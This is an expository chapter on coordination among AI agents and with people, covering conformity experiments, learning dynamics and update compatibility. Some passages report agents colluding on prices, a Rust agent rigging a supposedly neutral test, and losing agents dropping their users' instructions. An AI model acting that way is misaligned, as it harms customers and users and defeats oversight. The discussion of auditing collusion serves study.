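Copies of one model are easy to predict in that a guess about one applies to all of them. This helps when they need to make the same choice, as in the corridor, but does harm when they need to make different ones. For example, two robots that must use different lifts will block each other every time if both always choose the same lift, but only half the time if each picks one of two lifts at random.

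Anthropic repeatedly found agents making the same choices. When 30 agents started building a game at the same moment, 18 of them chose the same name for their branch, a separate working copy of the code. When agents were asked to write stories without guidance on the subject, they several times produced the same title. In another run, agents could choose any impressive project, and over half built one of two kinds of program and ran into similar problems. In a repeated game where agents could exchange messages, they all turned selfish in the same round, which reduced everyone's reward.

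The most wasteful example involved a shared system with limited capacity. The agents had no other way to coordinate, so each tried to get its jobs accepted by repeating its requests up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. Any one agent could have done this without much harm, but a policy like this can be disastrous when every agent adopts it.

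Similar agents can still share work well if they have a way to divide it. Anthropic asked 45 agents with a shared forum to look for security flaws in 15 software projects. The agents developed specialities and found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, the units of text that models process. Agents working separately, each assigned part of the code, found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens. But about half of the flaws the group found were in places the separate agents had not been told to search. In the code that both searched, the two methods were about equally efficient.

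Agents can also become alike by following one another. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024; revised version in *Science Advances*, 2026) tested this with groups of language-model agents choosing between two meaningless options. The program picked one agent at a time, showed it all the others' current choices, and asked it to choose again. Each agent chose about ten times, with no memory, reward or instruction to agree.

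Let m be the share of agents choosing the first option minus the share choosing the second. The probability that an agent picks the first option was close to

P(m) = ½ × [1 + tanh(β × m)]

where tanh is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1. Here β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority, and physicists use the same formula for atoms that line up in a magnet. Suppose 30 of 50 agents choose the first option, so that m is 0.2. With β at 0.5, the next agent picks that option with a probability of 0.55, and the majority tends to shrink. With β at 3, the probability is 0.77, and the majority grows. The dividing line is β = 1. To reach full agreement quickly, a group of N agents needs a β above roughly half the natural logarithm of N, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

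In groups of 50, agents running GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus agreed completely in all 20 simulations, while those running GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku never did. For most models, the tendency to conform weakened as groups grew. The largest group that could reliably agree was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still agreed reliably in groups of 1,000, the largest size tested. Stronger models could generally agree in larger groups, though all of these models are now old.

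Such a group is very predictable once a majority has formed, but not necessarily right. ScienceAlert notes that the experiment had no correct answer and did not test whether agents can divide work or resist a mistaken majority. A follow-up by members of the same team used questions with correct answers. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) reports that models that answered simple visual questions perfectly on their own often gave wrong answers after reading that a group had chosen them. They conformed more when the group supposedly consisted of scientists or judges than when it supposedly consisted of children.

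De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, added the agents' own preferences to the formula by replacing m with m + h, where h is positive if the model leans towards the first option. Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1. In an evenly divided group, an agent picks the first option with a probability of 0.60. If 90% of the group already favours the second option, that probability falls to 0.06, so the group stays with the second option even though every agent leans towards the first.

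The experiments covered nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. With Gemma 3 27B, groups could get stuck in this way on over 60% of the pairs. Some experiments added agents that never changed their opinion and were later removed. On one politically contested question, 35 of these agents changed the opinion of a group of 50, and the group kept its new opinion after they were removed. On renewable energy, even 225 could not produce a lasting change. The abstract refers to "small numbers" of adversarial agents, but 35 is not a small number relative to a group of 50. "Misaligned" here means only that a group has settled against its members' usual preference, which may or may not be harmful.

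These experiments show that it is risky to judge a group by testing one member. A designer can predict that copies will act alike and still not know which choice they will settle on, because that may depend on a few early moves. Using different models or giving agents different information can make them less likely to fail together, although the Llama agent's losses at dinner show that mixing models has its own risks. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on common rules, but adds that the forum's success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how readily the model collaborates.

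### Coordination at other people's expense

Agents that coordinate well can also do harm. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a market where each paid the same wholesale price and tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Without a way to send messages, they still matched prices to the penny by watching a public list.

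Suppose the wholesale price is 10, and four sellers share 100 customers who always buy the cheapest product. If all four charge 15, each sells to 25 customers and makes 125. A seller that drops its price to 14.99 gets all 100 customers and makes 499, but only until the others respond. If they then cut their prices to 10, nobody makes a profit. A seller that expects this response, and cares about later rounds, will leave its price at 15. Because the sellers can predict one another, the price stays high and customers pay more than they would if the sellers competed.

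The test for collusion is whether prices stay above the level that competition would produce. Matching prices alone don't prove it, since honest competitors that had all reached the lowest possible price would match too. *Colosseum* (2026), a method for auditing groups of agents that are supposed to cooperate on a task, similarly looks for agents that act on a hidden joint goal, rather than merely discuss one, and measures the damage to the original task. An auditor who only read messages would miss the sellers that colluded through the public list.

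The peaceful settlements in the programming experiment can raise the same problem. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to a contest to see which programming language ran fastest. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and when Rust won, the losers gave up their users' instructions. Only one language could be chosen, so somebody was bound to be disappointed, but the agents made the choice themselves. In other runs they asked a human.

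The remedies for broken promises work for harmful agreements as well as useful ones. Price-fixing sellers would also benefit from good reputations, reliable records and enforceable contracts, because these would stop any of them from cheating on the others. A designer who makes agents better at keeping agreements must therefore decide which agreements to allow, and give customers, users or someone acting for them a way to see and challenge those that aren't allowed.

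## Stability and adaptation among learning agents

Agents that share a goal and never mislead one another can still fail to coordinate because they all keep learning. Most guarantees for trial-and-error learning depend on the agent's surroundings behaving the same way throughout. That condition fails when the surroundings include other learning agents, and this non-stationarity kept the two corridor robots switching sides together.

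Even a single robot has to balance stability against adaptation when it decides how much of the past to use. If its partner goes right 60% of the time, a robot that relies on the last 10 meetings will wrongly favour left about 17% of the time, while one that relies on the last 100 will do so less than 2% of the time. But if the partner starts going left 60% of the time, the robot using 100 meetings will take about 50 meetings to switch to favouring left, and the robot using 10 will take only about five.

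### Breaking the deadlock

Two blocked robots pass at their next meeting only if exactly one of them switches sides. If both always switch after a failure, they stay blocked for ever. Suppose each switches with probability p. The chance that the first switches and the second doesn't is p(1 − p), and the reverse case is equally likely, so they pass with probability

2p(1 − p)

If both robots switch with the same probability p, the chance that exactly one switches is highest at p = ½, where it equals one half. They then need two further meetings on average, because an event with probability s takes 1/s attempts on average. If the robots switch with different probabilities, p and q, this chance is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

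| First robot switches | Second robot switches | Chance of passing at the next meeting | Average meetings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | They never pass |
| 10% | 10% | 18% | 5.6 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 2 |
| 10% | 90% | 82% | 1.2 |
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 1 |

Pairs of robots do badly when both are cautious or both are eager. The best pair is one robot that stays put and one that adapts, and they need only a single meeting to coordinate. If either robot switches half the time, the chance of passing is 50% whatever the other robot does, so the other robot gains nothing by adapting.

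The robots need some way to decide which of them stays put, such as a rule that the robot with the lower serial number keeps its side. If two companies each program their robots to wait for the other robot to move, the robots block each other just as permanently as two robots that always switch sides.

### What the stable robot gives up

Suppose the stable robot always goes right, and someone stacks boxes on that side just before the place where the robots meet. Its partner still gets past, but the stable robot stops at the boxes every time. The partner can't help by adapting, because the boxes block the stable robot whichever side the partner chooses.

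As a compromise, the stable robot could change sides after three failures in a row, while its partner still changes after one. The stable robot then fails three times at the boxes and moves to the left. At the fourth meeting it blocks its partner, which is still going right. The partner changes sides, and the fifth meeting works. The boxes have led to four failed meetings for the stable robot, compared with 21 if it had waited for 20 failures before changing sides.

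Waiting for several failures before switching also makes a robot less likely to react to accidents. If one meeting in ten fails by accident, for example because a person steps in the way, any given three meetings in a row will all fail this way only once in 1,000 times. But if two robots each wait for three failures, they will switch at the same moment and go on blocking each other.

### Learning at different speeds

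The same problem arises when agents adjust something continuous. Nekoei, Badrinaaraayanan and colleagues (2023), in *Dealing With Non-stationarity in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use an example with three agents that each get a noisy reading of the same hidden number. Each agent multiplies its reading by a weight, and the team's answer is the average of the three results. The hidden number has a variance of 1 and the noise in each reading a variance of 0.5. If the other two agents use weights a and b, the weight that minimises the team's average squared error is

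2 − ⅔(a + b)

The team does best when all three weights are 6/7, or about 0.86. The table shows what happens if the agents start with weights of zero and repeatedly apply this formula, either all at once or one after another.

| Round | Each agent's weight, updating all at once | The three weights, updating in turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00, 0.67, 0.22 |
| 2 | −0.67 | 1.41, 0.91, 0.45 |
| 3 | 2.89 | 1.09, 0.97, 0.63 |
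| 4 | −1.85 | 0.93, 0.96, 0.74 |

When the three agents update at the same time, each corrects the whole team's error, so together they correct far too much. Their distance from the best weight grows by a third each round. When they take turns, each agent accounts for the previous agent's update, and the weights settle.

Nekoei and colleagues prove that taking turns to update policies works in general for agents with a shared reward, provided that each agent can find its best response to the others' current policies. No update can make the team's result worse, and the result has an upper limit, so it must level off. The agents may still end up with a poor solution, because the proof shows only that none of them can improve the result by changing its policy alone. Suppose passing on the left saves time and is worth 2 to each robot, while passing on the right is worth 1. Two robots that already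 pass on the right will stay there, since one that switched alone would block the other.

Taking turns is also slow, because only one agent learns at a time. Nekoei and colleagues therefore let one agent learn fast while the others learn slowly, and rotate the fast role. They tested this on 12 cooperative tasks, including fetching shelves in a warehouse and fighting battles in the video game StarCraft. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score rose from 0.53 to 0.60 with one standard learning algorithm and from 0.36 to 0.40 with another.

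Some of this gain may come from having more settings to tune. The new method has two learning rates and a rotation period, while ordinary learning has one learning rate. When the researchers gave each method 50 trials to find good settings, the new method did better on seven of ten tasks. The agents also have to agree on the schedule in advance, which is possible when a warehouse operator arranges it but not when two strangers meet in a corridor.

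### Win or learn fast

An agent can instead adjust its learning rate according to how well it is doing. Bowling and Veloso (2002), in *Multiagent learning using a variable learning rate*, introduced the "win or learn fast" rule, under which an agent learns quickly when it is losing and slowly when it is winning. Bowling (2003), in *Multiagent Learning in the Presence of Agents with Limitations*, explains that an agent that is doing badly needs to change, while one that is doing better than expected should be careful because the others will probably change their policies soon.

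Suppose both players in matching pennies keep shifting their probabilities towards whichever choice would earn more at that moment. Each keeps reacting to the other's latest shift, so their probabilities circle the even split forever without reaching it.

The rule turns this circle into a spiral. Bowling defines a player as winning if its current policy earns more against the opponent's current policy than its equilibrium policy would. In games like this one, a player is winning exactly when it is moving away from the equilibrium, so it moves away slowly and comes back fast. If the fast rate is twice the slow one, each lap cuts the distance from the equilibrium to a quarter of what it was. For example, if the first player starts at 50% heads and the second at 70%, then one lap later the first is again at 50% and the second is at 55%.

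Bowling proves that in games with two players and two actions, the players' policies always converge to an equilibrium if they learn in very small steps. Only one player has to use the rule, but it must know its own payoffs, an equilibrium and the exact probabilities in its opponent's policy, which it would rarely know in practice. A more practical version needs none of this information and counts a player as winning if its current policy does better than the average of its past ones. This version has no proof of convergence, but in rock-paper-scissors it spiralled towards the equilibrium over a million steps, while the same algorithm with a single learning speed kept circling.

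An agent's actions can be unpredictable even after its policy has settled. In matching pennies, both players end up showing heads half the time, so an observer can predict their future policies but not their next moves. The rule that a losing agent learns fast works when one player's gain is the other's loss, because the players then learn at different speeds. It does not help the robots blocked in the corridor, because both are losing and so both learn fast.

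Agents can also try to anticipate how others will learn. Foerster (2018), in *Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describes agents that choose their policies partly to influence what the other agent learns next. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do, ordinary learners end up betraying each other. The agents that anticipated each other's learning discovered "tit for tat", copying the partner's last move, and earned more. Foerster leaves open how an agent could anticipate another's learning without knowing the other's rewards or observations.

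### Labelling old experience

Many learning systems keep a memory of past experience and train on random samples from it, a technique called experience replay. This makes training steadier and lets the system learn more from each experience. When several agents learn at once, however, the memory mixes records of how partners used to behave with records of how they behave now. A corridor robot might have one record in which going right failed and another in which it worked, and nothing to show that its partner changed in between.

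Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tried two ways of handling this. The first weights each stored record by the probability that the other agents would take the same actions now, divided by the probability at the time. Records of actions the other agents now take less often therefore count for less. If a partner used to go left half the time and now does so 10% of the time, a record of it going left gets a weight of 0.2, and a record of it going right gets 1.8.

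The second method keeps old experience at full weight but labels it with a "policy fingerprint". An agent could in principle take the other agents' whole policies as an input, but a neural network's policy may consist of many thousands of numbers. Foerster and colleagues noticed that the agent only has to tell apart the policies that occur in its own memory, which lie along a single path from untrained to trained. Two numbers are enough to show a policy's position on that path: the number of training rounds so far and the exploration rate, which is how often agents act at random to try things out. In their experiments, the exploration rate fell from 100% to 2% over the first 1,500 of 2,500 training episodes.

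They tested both methods in StarCraft battles between teams of three or five soldiers, with each soldier controlled by a separate agent. Replaying unlabelled experience worked better than no replay, even though much of it was out of date. Fingerprints improved results greatly for agents whose networks had no memory of earlier steps in the battle. Weighting helped only slightly. Once agents seldom acted at random, most memories got weights close to zero, so a few dominated the learning.

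Agents whose networks remembered earlier steps gained less, and in the smaller battle neither method helped them. When such an agent sees its teammates making many random-looking moves, it can infer that the stored experience comes from early in training, so their behaviour already implicitly signals how far they have learned.

The fingerprint takes little computation, but it only makes sense among agents that train together and know the training schedule. Knowing that a stranger has completed 2,000 rounds of training would not help much, because the stranger may have learned to pass on the other side. The fingerprint helps an agent learn from experience gathered while its partners were changing, but the partners still change as much as before, and their next change is no easier to predict.

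### Learning with forecasts

Some changes are easy to foresee, such as traffic slowing in snow or a cleaning machine that might block part of a corridor every Friday. *Prediction-aware Learning in Multi-agent Systems* (Capitaine, Boursier et al., 2025) points out that earlier guarantees for learning in changing games get weaker the more a game changes, even when the change follows a simple pattern. In the paper's example, the payoffs alternate between two tables, one for odd rounds and one for even rounds. Anyone who noticed this could predict the payoffs in every round, but the earlier guarantees become useless because the total amount of change keeps growing.

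In their setting, one of a fixed list of conditions holds in each round, such as "clear" or "icy". Each agent forecasts the condition and then chooses how likely it is to take each action. Afterwards it learns the true condition and what each of its possible actions would have cost. Their algorithm, POMWU, keeps a separate set of action weights for every condition:

1. The agent picks the set that belongs to the condition it has forecast.
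2. It lowers the weight of each action according to what that action cost the last time this condition occurred, on the assumption that the cost will be similar. It then chooses actions in proportion to the weights.
3. Once it knows the true condition, it multiplies each weight in that condition's set by exp(−η × cost), where η is the learning rate.

Suppose a driver with equal weights for a bridge and a tunnel finds that on an icy day the bridge would have cost 1 and the tunnel 0. With η at 0.5, the bridge's weight in the "icy" set falls from 1 to 0.61. When the driver next forecasts ice, step 2 temporarily lowers it to 0.37, so she takes the bridge with probability 0.27. Her weights for clear days stay the same. A wrong forecast may lead to one bad trip, but it doesn't spoil what she has learned, because step 3 always updates the set for the true condition.

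The guarantee concerns regret, which here means an agent's total cost minus what it would have paid with the best fixed choice for each condition, judged in hindsight. If every agent uses POMWU with a suitable learning rate, the sum of their regrets is at most a constant times

J × ln K × (L + mJ)

where J is the number of agents, K the number of actions each can choose from, m the number of conditions, and L the total number of wrong forecasts. The number of rounds doesn't appear. If the agents eventually stop making mistakes, L stops growing and the average regret per round shrinks towards zero, as it would in a game that never changed. If they go on misjudging 5% of rounds, L grows with time and the formula no longer promises this.

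These results assume that the list of conditions is finite, that costs have a known limit, and that agents find out what the actions they didn't take would have cost. Drivers, for example, rarely learn how long the other route would have taken. The number of wrong forecasts stays bounded if a rule the agents can learn predicts the conditions perfectly. If other agents behave arbitrarily, the guarantee is weaker, and regret can grow with the square root of the number of rounds.

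Capitaine and colleagues tested POMWU in a simulated road network where agents sent goods between cities. The agents forecast road conditions from data that could represent a weather report. Agents that ignored the conditions built up regret at a steady rate, while those using POMWU did much better. An increasing share of the remaining regret came from rounds with wrong forecasts, so the forecasts had become the main weakness.

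However, the agents forecast the weather and the roads, not one another's intentions. Suppose two corridor robots pass on the right on ordinary days and on the left on cleaning days. If each independently misjudges the day 10% of the time, they will disagree on 18% of days and block each other. With a shared forecast, they would always choose the same side, even when the forecast was wrong. Capitaine and colleagues find that their guarantee for individual agents also requires one fewer condition when the forecast is shared.

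### Fixed and learned signals

Designers face the same choice with signals. If they fix what a signal means, the receiver can rely on it, but the agents can't use it for anything the designers didn't foresee. Agents that invent their own signals can suit them to the task, but the receiver has to learn what a signal means while the sender is still changing when to send it. Pilarski, Butcher and colleagues (2022), in *The Frost Hollow Experiments*, describe this kind of learning as a continuing challenge and look for an approach between fixed and invented signals.

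One solution is Pavlovian signalling, in which an agent learns a prediction and sends a fixed signal whenever the prediction crosses a set threshold. It is named after Ivan Pavlov, whose dogs learned to predict food from the sound of a bell but responded to that prediction with a fixed reflex, salivation. The agent's predictions can improve without any change in the rule that turns them into signals.

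In *Pavlovian Signalling with General Value Functions in Agent-Agent Temporal Decision Making*, Butcher, Brenneis and colleagues (2022) tested this in a game called Frost Hollow. A character moves along a row of seven squares and gathers heat in the middle. It earns a point for every 6 units of heat, which take 12 steps to gather. A cold wind blows regularly and removes all the heat the character has gathered unless the character is at either end of the row, three steps from the middle. In the simplest version, the wind blows for two steps out of every ten, so the character has to take shelter at least once for each point. It can earn at most 50 points in 1,000 steps.

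Two learning agents share control. The first observes only whether the wind is blowing, and learns to predict how many steps remain until the next gust. At every step it moves its estimate towards 1 plus its estimate at the following step, or towards 1 if the wind has arrived. For example, if an estimate of 5 is followed by an estimate of 3, the target is 4, and a learning rate of 0.1 moves the first estimate from 5 to 4.9. It sends a 1 if its estimate is 3 or less and a 0 otherwise. The second agent receives this signal, its position, its heat and whether the wind is blowing, and learns by trial and error where to move.

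The second agent earned nothing without the signal. With it, the pair came close to, and sometimes matched, the results of a pair whose first agent could see exactly when the next gust was due. This held whether the gaps between gusts were constant, random or slowly drifting. Learning to use the signal took far longer than learning to produce it. The first agent learned to predict the wind within 500 steps, while the second took about 600 episodes of 1,000 steps each to get close to its best performance.

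One version of the first agent could not track time. Its estimate wrongly rose as the wind approached, but with a suitable learning rate it crossed the threshold at regular times. The second agent learned to use these signals about as well as those from the other versions, although they no longer meant what the designers intended. With a slower learning rate, the estimate changed too slowly and the pair earned almost nothing. The second agent needed a regular link between the signal and the wind.

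Butcher and colleagues also gave the signal to a person in virtual reality, as a vibration in a hand-held controller. In a typical trial with evenly spaced gusts, the signal gave useful warnings from the second gust onward. In a harder trial with random gaps between gusts, the signal was unreliable, the wind caught the participant several times, and he went back to relying on his own sense of time. He was the only participant and a member of the research team, so these results are preliminary.

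The method is less flexible than a learned language. The designers set the threshold at 3 because the character needs three steps to reach shelter, and a slower character would get the warning too late. The receiver also can't learn about anything except the wind from a single 0 or 1.

### Partners an agent has never met

In Frost Hollow, the fixed threshold gave the second agent something steady to learn from while the first kept adjusting to the wind. The corridor robot that keeps to its side gives its partner the same steadiness, as a slow learner does for a fast one. These results support the limited conclusion that stability in one part of a system can make adaptation possible in another. The other part must still be able to adapt, and recent tests with unfamiliar partners show that it may not be.

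*Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that adapt by reading a record of their recent experience, without any change to their networks. The agents played a cooking game in which two players with a limited view prepare and deliver changing recipes, and lose points for wrong deliveries. They learned from about 150 million steps of play with 80 partners, then played with hand-written partners of four kinds, some of which could nearly complete the task alone. Each partner kept the same policy for 100 episodes, which gave the agent plenty of time to adapt to it.

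| Method | Average score with new partners in familiar kitchens | Average score with new partners in new kitchens |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm Distillation, which imitates how other agents improved | 8.1 | 2.6 |
| Decision-Pretrained Transformer, which imitates expert actions | 7.4 | 6.9 |
| AMAGO-Offline, which learns to maximise reward | 8.3 | 3.4 |
| Random actions | 7.4 | 8.0 |

Random actions score above zero because the most capable partners deliver meals without help. In one kitchen, with the partners that needed the most help, random actions scored 0 while the two imitation methods scored −18.0 and −23.4, apparently because their agents got in the way.

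Scores also stayed flat from the first episodes to the last in almost every case. Longer records, larger networks and information about the partner's actions did not change this. Jing and colleagues conclude that the agents followed one average policy whoever they were playing with. The study covers a single game, and the researchers deliberately made the test partners very different from those in training. But the agents' failure to adapt can't be due to non-stationarity, because their partners never changed.

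Other researchers are trying to give agents the missing ability to adapt to their teammates. In *PADiff*, Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary reinforcement learning tends to settle on one dominant way of cooperating. They use a diffusion model to keep several ways available and give it predictions about the teammate to help it choose among them. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) tests whether language-model agents that share no training or agreed protocol can adapt to each other in ordinary language.

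Partners that change are harder to study. *Shapley Machine* (2025) distinguishes theories in which a teammate's policy can change during an episode from those in which it changes only between episodes. According to *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026), most experiments use partners that follow simple hand-written rules or policies frozen after training. An agent could learn to predict all of these partners perfectly and still block a copy of itself in the corridor, because each would move to the side the other was about to leave.

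## Stability and adaptation with human partners

Designers can't set how fast a person learns, as they can with a machine, so they can't rely on schedules of fast and slow learners when the partner is human. This makes Klein and colleagues' claim that adaptable agents are hard to work with more important. They argue that people need to predict a partner, do so mainly from its past behaviour, discover changes too late and then become less willing to adapt themselves. Experiments have since tested parts of this argument.

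### An update that breaks a habit

A software update is the simplest change to study because it happens all at once. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) describe a doctor whose AI system predicts which patients will be readmitted to hospital. The system is right 95% of the time, and over a year she learns that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is right 98% of the time but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this, so she may make worse decisions than before, even though the system is more accurate.

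The compatibility score measures how far an update preserves what the old version got right:

compatibility = (cases that both versions get right) ÷ (cases that the old version gets right)

Suppose the old model is right on 80 of 100 cases. The new model is right on 90, including 72 of those 80, so its compatibility with the old model is 72 ÷ 80, or 0.90. It corrects 18 of the old model's 20 errors but makes 8 new ones, all on cases where the user had learned to rely on the system. Here, a score of 0.90 is no better than chance, because a model that is right on 90% of all cases would also be right on about 90% of the old model's successes if its errors were unrelated to the old model's.

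In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, users earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice, lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice, and earned nothing for doing the work themselves. A user who knew exactly when to trust the old model would make $3.20 on the 100 cases. If she kept the same habits after the update, she would earn $2.88 on the 72 cases the model still got right and lose $1.28 on the 8 new errors, for a total of $1.60. The better model would halve her income until she learned where it now fails, after which she could make $3.60.

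Online workers judged whether boxes were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. The correct answers were random, so workers couldn't learn the task itself, only when to trust Marvin. Marvin was right 80% of the time, and its errors followed a rule, such as failing on blue squares. After 75 of the 150 boxes, its accuracy rose to 85%. For some workers the rule stayed the same. For others it narrowed, for example to small blue squares, so there were no new errors. For the rest, Marvin began to fail on boxes it used to get right.

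Bansal and colleagues found that compatible updates raised the team's earnings, while the incompatible update left the team worse off than no update at all. Earnings fell after the incompatible update, then levelled off again as workers learned the new rule. Workers had relied on the system's past behaviour, and they discovered the change by losing money. Updates hurt the team only when they removed behaviour that workers relied on.

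Bansal and colleagues mention updates to Tesla's Autopilot as a real case with similar problems. For a language-model agent, a developer could calculate the same score by giving the old and new versions the same tasks. But the box experiment can't show how much people lose when such an agent changes. Marvin gave simple answers, and workers found out at once whether each one was right, whereas a language-model agent's mistakes may be hidden in a long document and go unnoticed for weeks.

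### Training a compatible update

Ordinary retraining does not take the old model into account. Bansal and colleagues trained models on 200 examples and then on 5,000 to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans. The larger training set improved performance in all six comparisons, but compatibility, the share of the old model's correct predictions that the new model also got right, was only between 0.40 and 0.76.

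Their remedy adds a penalty to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × (ordinary loss on the cases that the old version got right)

If λ is 1, a mistake on a case the old model got right counts double. Training the new model to imitate the old one would also preserve the old errors, which this formula avoids. As λ rose, compatibility at first improved with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility required a much larger loss. Developers can therefore often gain some compatibility while giving up little accuracy.

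The score treats all of the old model's successes alike, but a user who never trusted the system in certain cases loses nothing if the new model fails in them. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) therefore adapts the method to individual users. One variant improved the trade-off by 72% for one type of user but worsened it by 21% for another.

### Learned partners in a card game

Researchers often cite a study of the card game Hanabi as evidence that people dislike learning agents. In Hanabi, players try to stack cards of each colour in order, for a maximum of 25 points. They can see their partner's cards but not their own, and can communicate only through a limited number of hints. Each hint identifies all the cards of one colour or number. Good players infer more from a hint than its literal meaning, so they depend heavily on shared conventions.

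In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021), 29 people played three games with each of two AI partners, without being told which was which. SmartBot followed hand-written rules. Other-Play was trained with a reinforcement learning method meant to prevent private conventions that only its training partners would understand.

Scores with SmartBot and Other-Play did not differ significantly, but when participants compared the partners directly, they favoured SmartBot on seven of eight questions, including which they trusted more, which they understood more and which was more reliable. The exception was mental workload. Some comments suggest that people found Other-Play less work because they had given up trying to coordinate with it. One participant scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot, but still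 strongly preferred SmartBot.

Experienced players rated Other-Play much lower than novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts recognise familiar situations and know what usually follows, so much of that knowledge becomes useless when a partner plays unconventionally. This only partly supports the assumption that people predict from past behaviour, because the experts were judging a new partner by their experience of other players.

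Teams did about as well with the partner they understood less, which also casts some doubt on whether people must understand a partner to coordinate with it. But with 29 people, the study could have missed a real difference in scores. It also measured predictability by asking which partner was more "reliable", which is not quite the same as more predictable.

Neither Other-Play nor SmartBot adapted during the games. Other-Play had finished learning before it played with people. The study therefore compares two ways of producing a fixed policy and doesn't test what happens when a partner keeps changing.

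*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by the same group, tested eight partners with 241 people and shows that learning itself was not the problem. Some of the highest teamwork ratings went to partners trained by off-belief learning, which starts from what the cards and hints literally show and avoids arbitrary conventions. Other-Play and SmartBot received comparable ratings. The article presents this as largely agreeing with the 2021 study, although that study found a clear preference for SmartBot.

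Participants could also press a button whenever their partner made a questionable move. Of the presses that followed a played card, 43% came after the partner had played a card it already knew would not fit. People evidently noticed moves that no plan could justify, but variety did not bother them in the same way. Apart from one that moved at random, partners with a more varied mix of actions got better ratings (a correlation of 0.30), and variety predicted ratings better than the team's score did (0.20). These correlations come from only seven partners, and Siu and colleagues expect people to want more repetition in work such as manufacturing.

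### Robots that lead and yield

Other experiments used agents that adapted to the person. In *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017) consider a person and a robot carrying a table through a door. The task goes better if the robot faces the door, because its sensor can then see the way. A person who doesn't know this may want to turn the table the other way, and if the two push in opposite directions, the table doesn't move.

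In the robot's model, after each disagreement the person switches to the robot's strategy with probability α, called the person's adaptability, and otherwise keeps their own. Because α is unknown at first, the robot starts by giving equal probability to the values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, which average 0.5. If the person refuses to switch once, Bayes' rule lowers the average to 0.25, and a second refusal lowers it to 0.17. If the person switches at the first disagreement, the average rises to 0.75. The robot keeps to the better strategy while the person seems likely to switch to it, and adopts the person's strategy once that seems unlikely.

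Sixty-nine people tried the task online with a simulated robot, and all of them initially preferred the worse strategy. With the mutually adaptive robot, 57% ended up using the better one, compared with 26% with a robot that had learned their preference by swapping roles with them. A third robot never gave way, so everyone had to follow it. People rated the adaptive robot as more trustworthy than the one that never gave way, and about as trustworthy as the one that learned their preference. In their comments, 26% of those who worked with the adaptive robot said it had tried to anticipate them or understood what they wanted.

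In an earlier pilot with 30 people, robot and person kept switching back and forth in 23% of runs, like the two robots in the corridor. The robot considered only the previous step. If both switched at once and the person then returned to their original plan, the robot had just been following that same plan, so it mistook the person's stubbornness for willingness to follow. Its adaptation confused people because it was badly timed and based on a wrong inference, and some participants were strongly dissatisfied. Nikolaidis and colleagues solved the problem by having the robot consider three steps.

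The results also suggest that some people adapt less to an adaptive partner because they can predict that it will adapt to them, rather than because it confuses them. In a follow-up where people had to pass a robot in a hallway, one participant explained not adapting by saying, "I knew that the robot would change if I stood my ground." The low figure for the robot that learned people's preferences may have a similar explanation, since a partner that always accommodates people gives them little reason to change.

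Willingness to adapt seems to be partly a stable trait. Among 58 people, those who had not adapted when carrying the table were also less likely to adapt in the hallway. An experiment in which 43 people repeated the table task did not support Nikolaidis and colleagues' hypothesis that stubborn people would trust the adaptive robot more over time and then become more willing to follow it.

In a second experiment, reported in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017), 51 people used a joystick to steer a physical robot arm towards one of two bottles. The researchers first asked each person which bottle they wanted, then designated the other as the better choice. Only the robot could move the arm, so it could have ignored the person. The researchers therefore penalised it for disagreeing.

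The robot's reward was 11 for the better bottle and 10 for the other, and each step of clear disagreement subtracted 0.32. Three such steps reduce the reward by 0.96, slightly less than the 1 point gained from the better bottle, while four reduce it by 1.28. If the person will never give way, the robot therefore benefits from insisting only when the arm has almost reached the better bottle.

With the mutually adaptive robot, 9 of 16 people chose the better bottle in the last of three trials. With a robot that followed their preference, 15 of 17 chose the worse bottle every time. A robot with a fixed policy always fetched the better bottle, but people trusted it least. They trusted the adaptive robot significantly more than the fixed one, and not significantly more or less than the robot that followed their preference.

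The comparison of trust has a flaw. The researchers warned people in both adaptive conditions that the robot had "a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs. They describe no such warning for the fixed robot, which ignored people the most. Some of the lost trust may therefore come from surprise, which a warning might have reduced. Neither experiment included a question about how predictable the robot was. Together, the experiments show that an agent can adapt to people without losing their trust, which one would not expect from the original claim.

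### A partner with adjustable settings

In those experiments the robot decided when to change, but in *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) let the person decide. They used a version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Both cooks receive a reward of 1 for each delivery.

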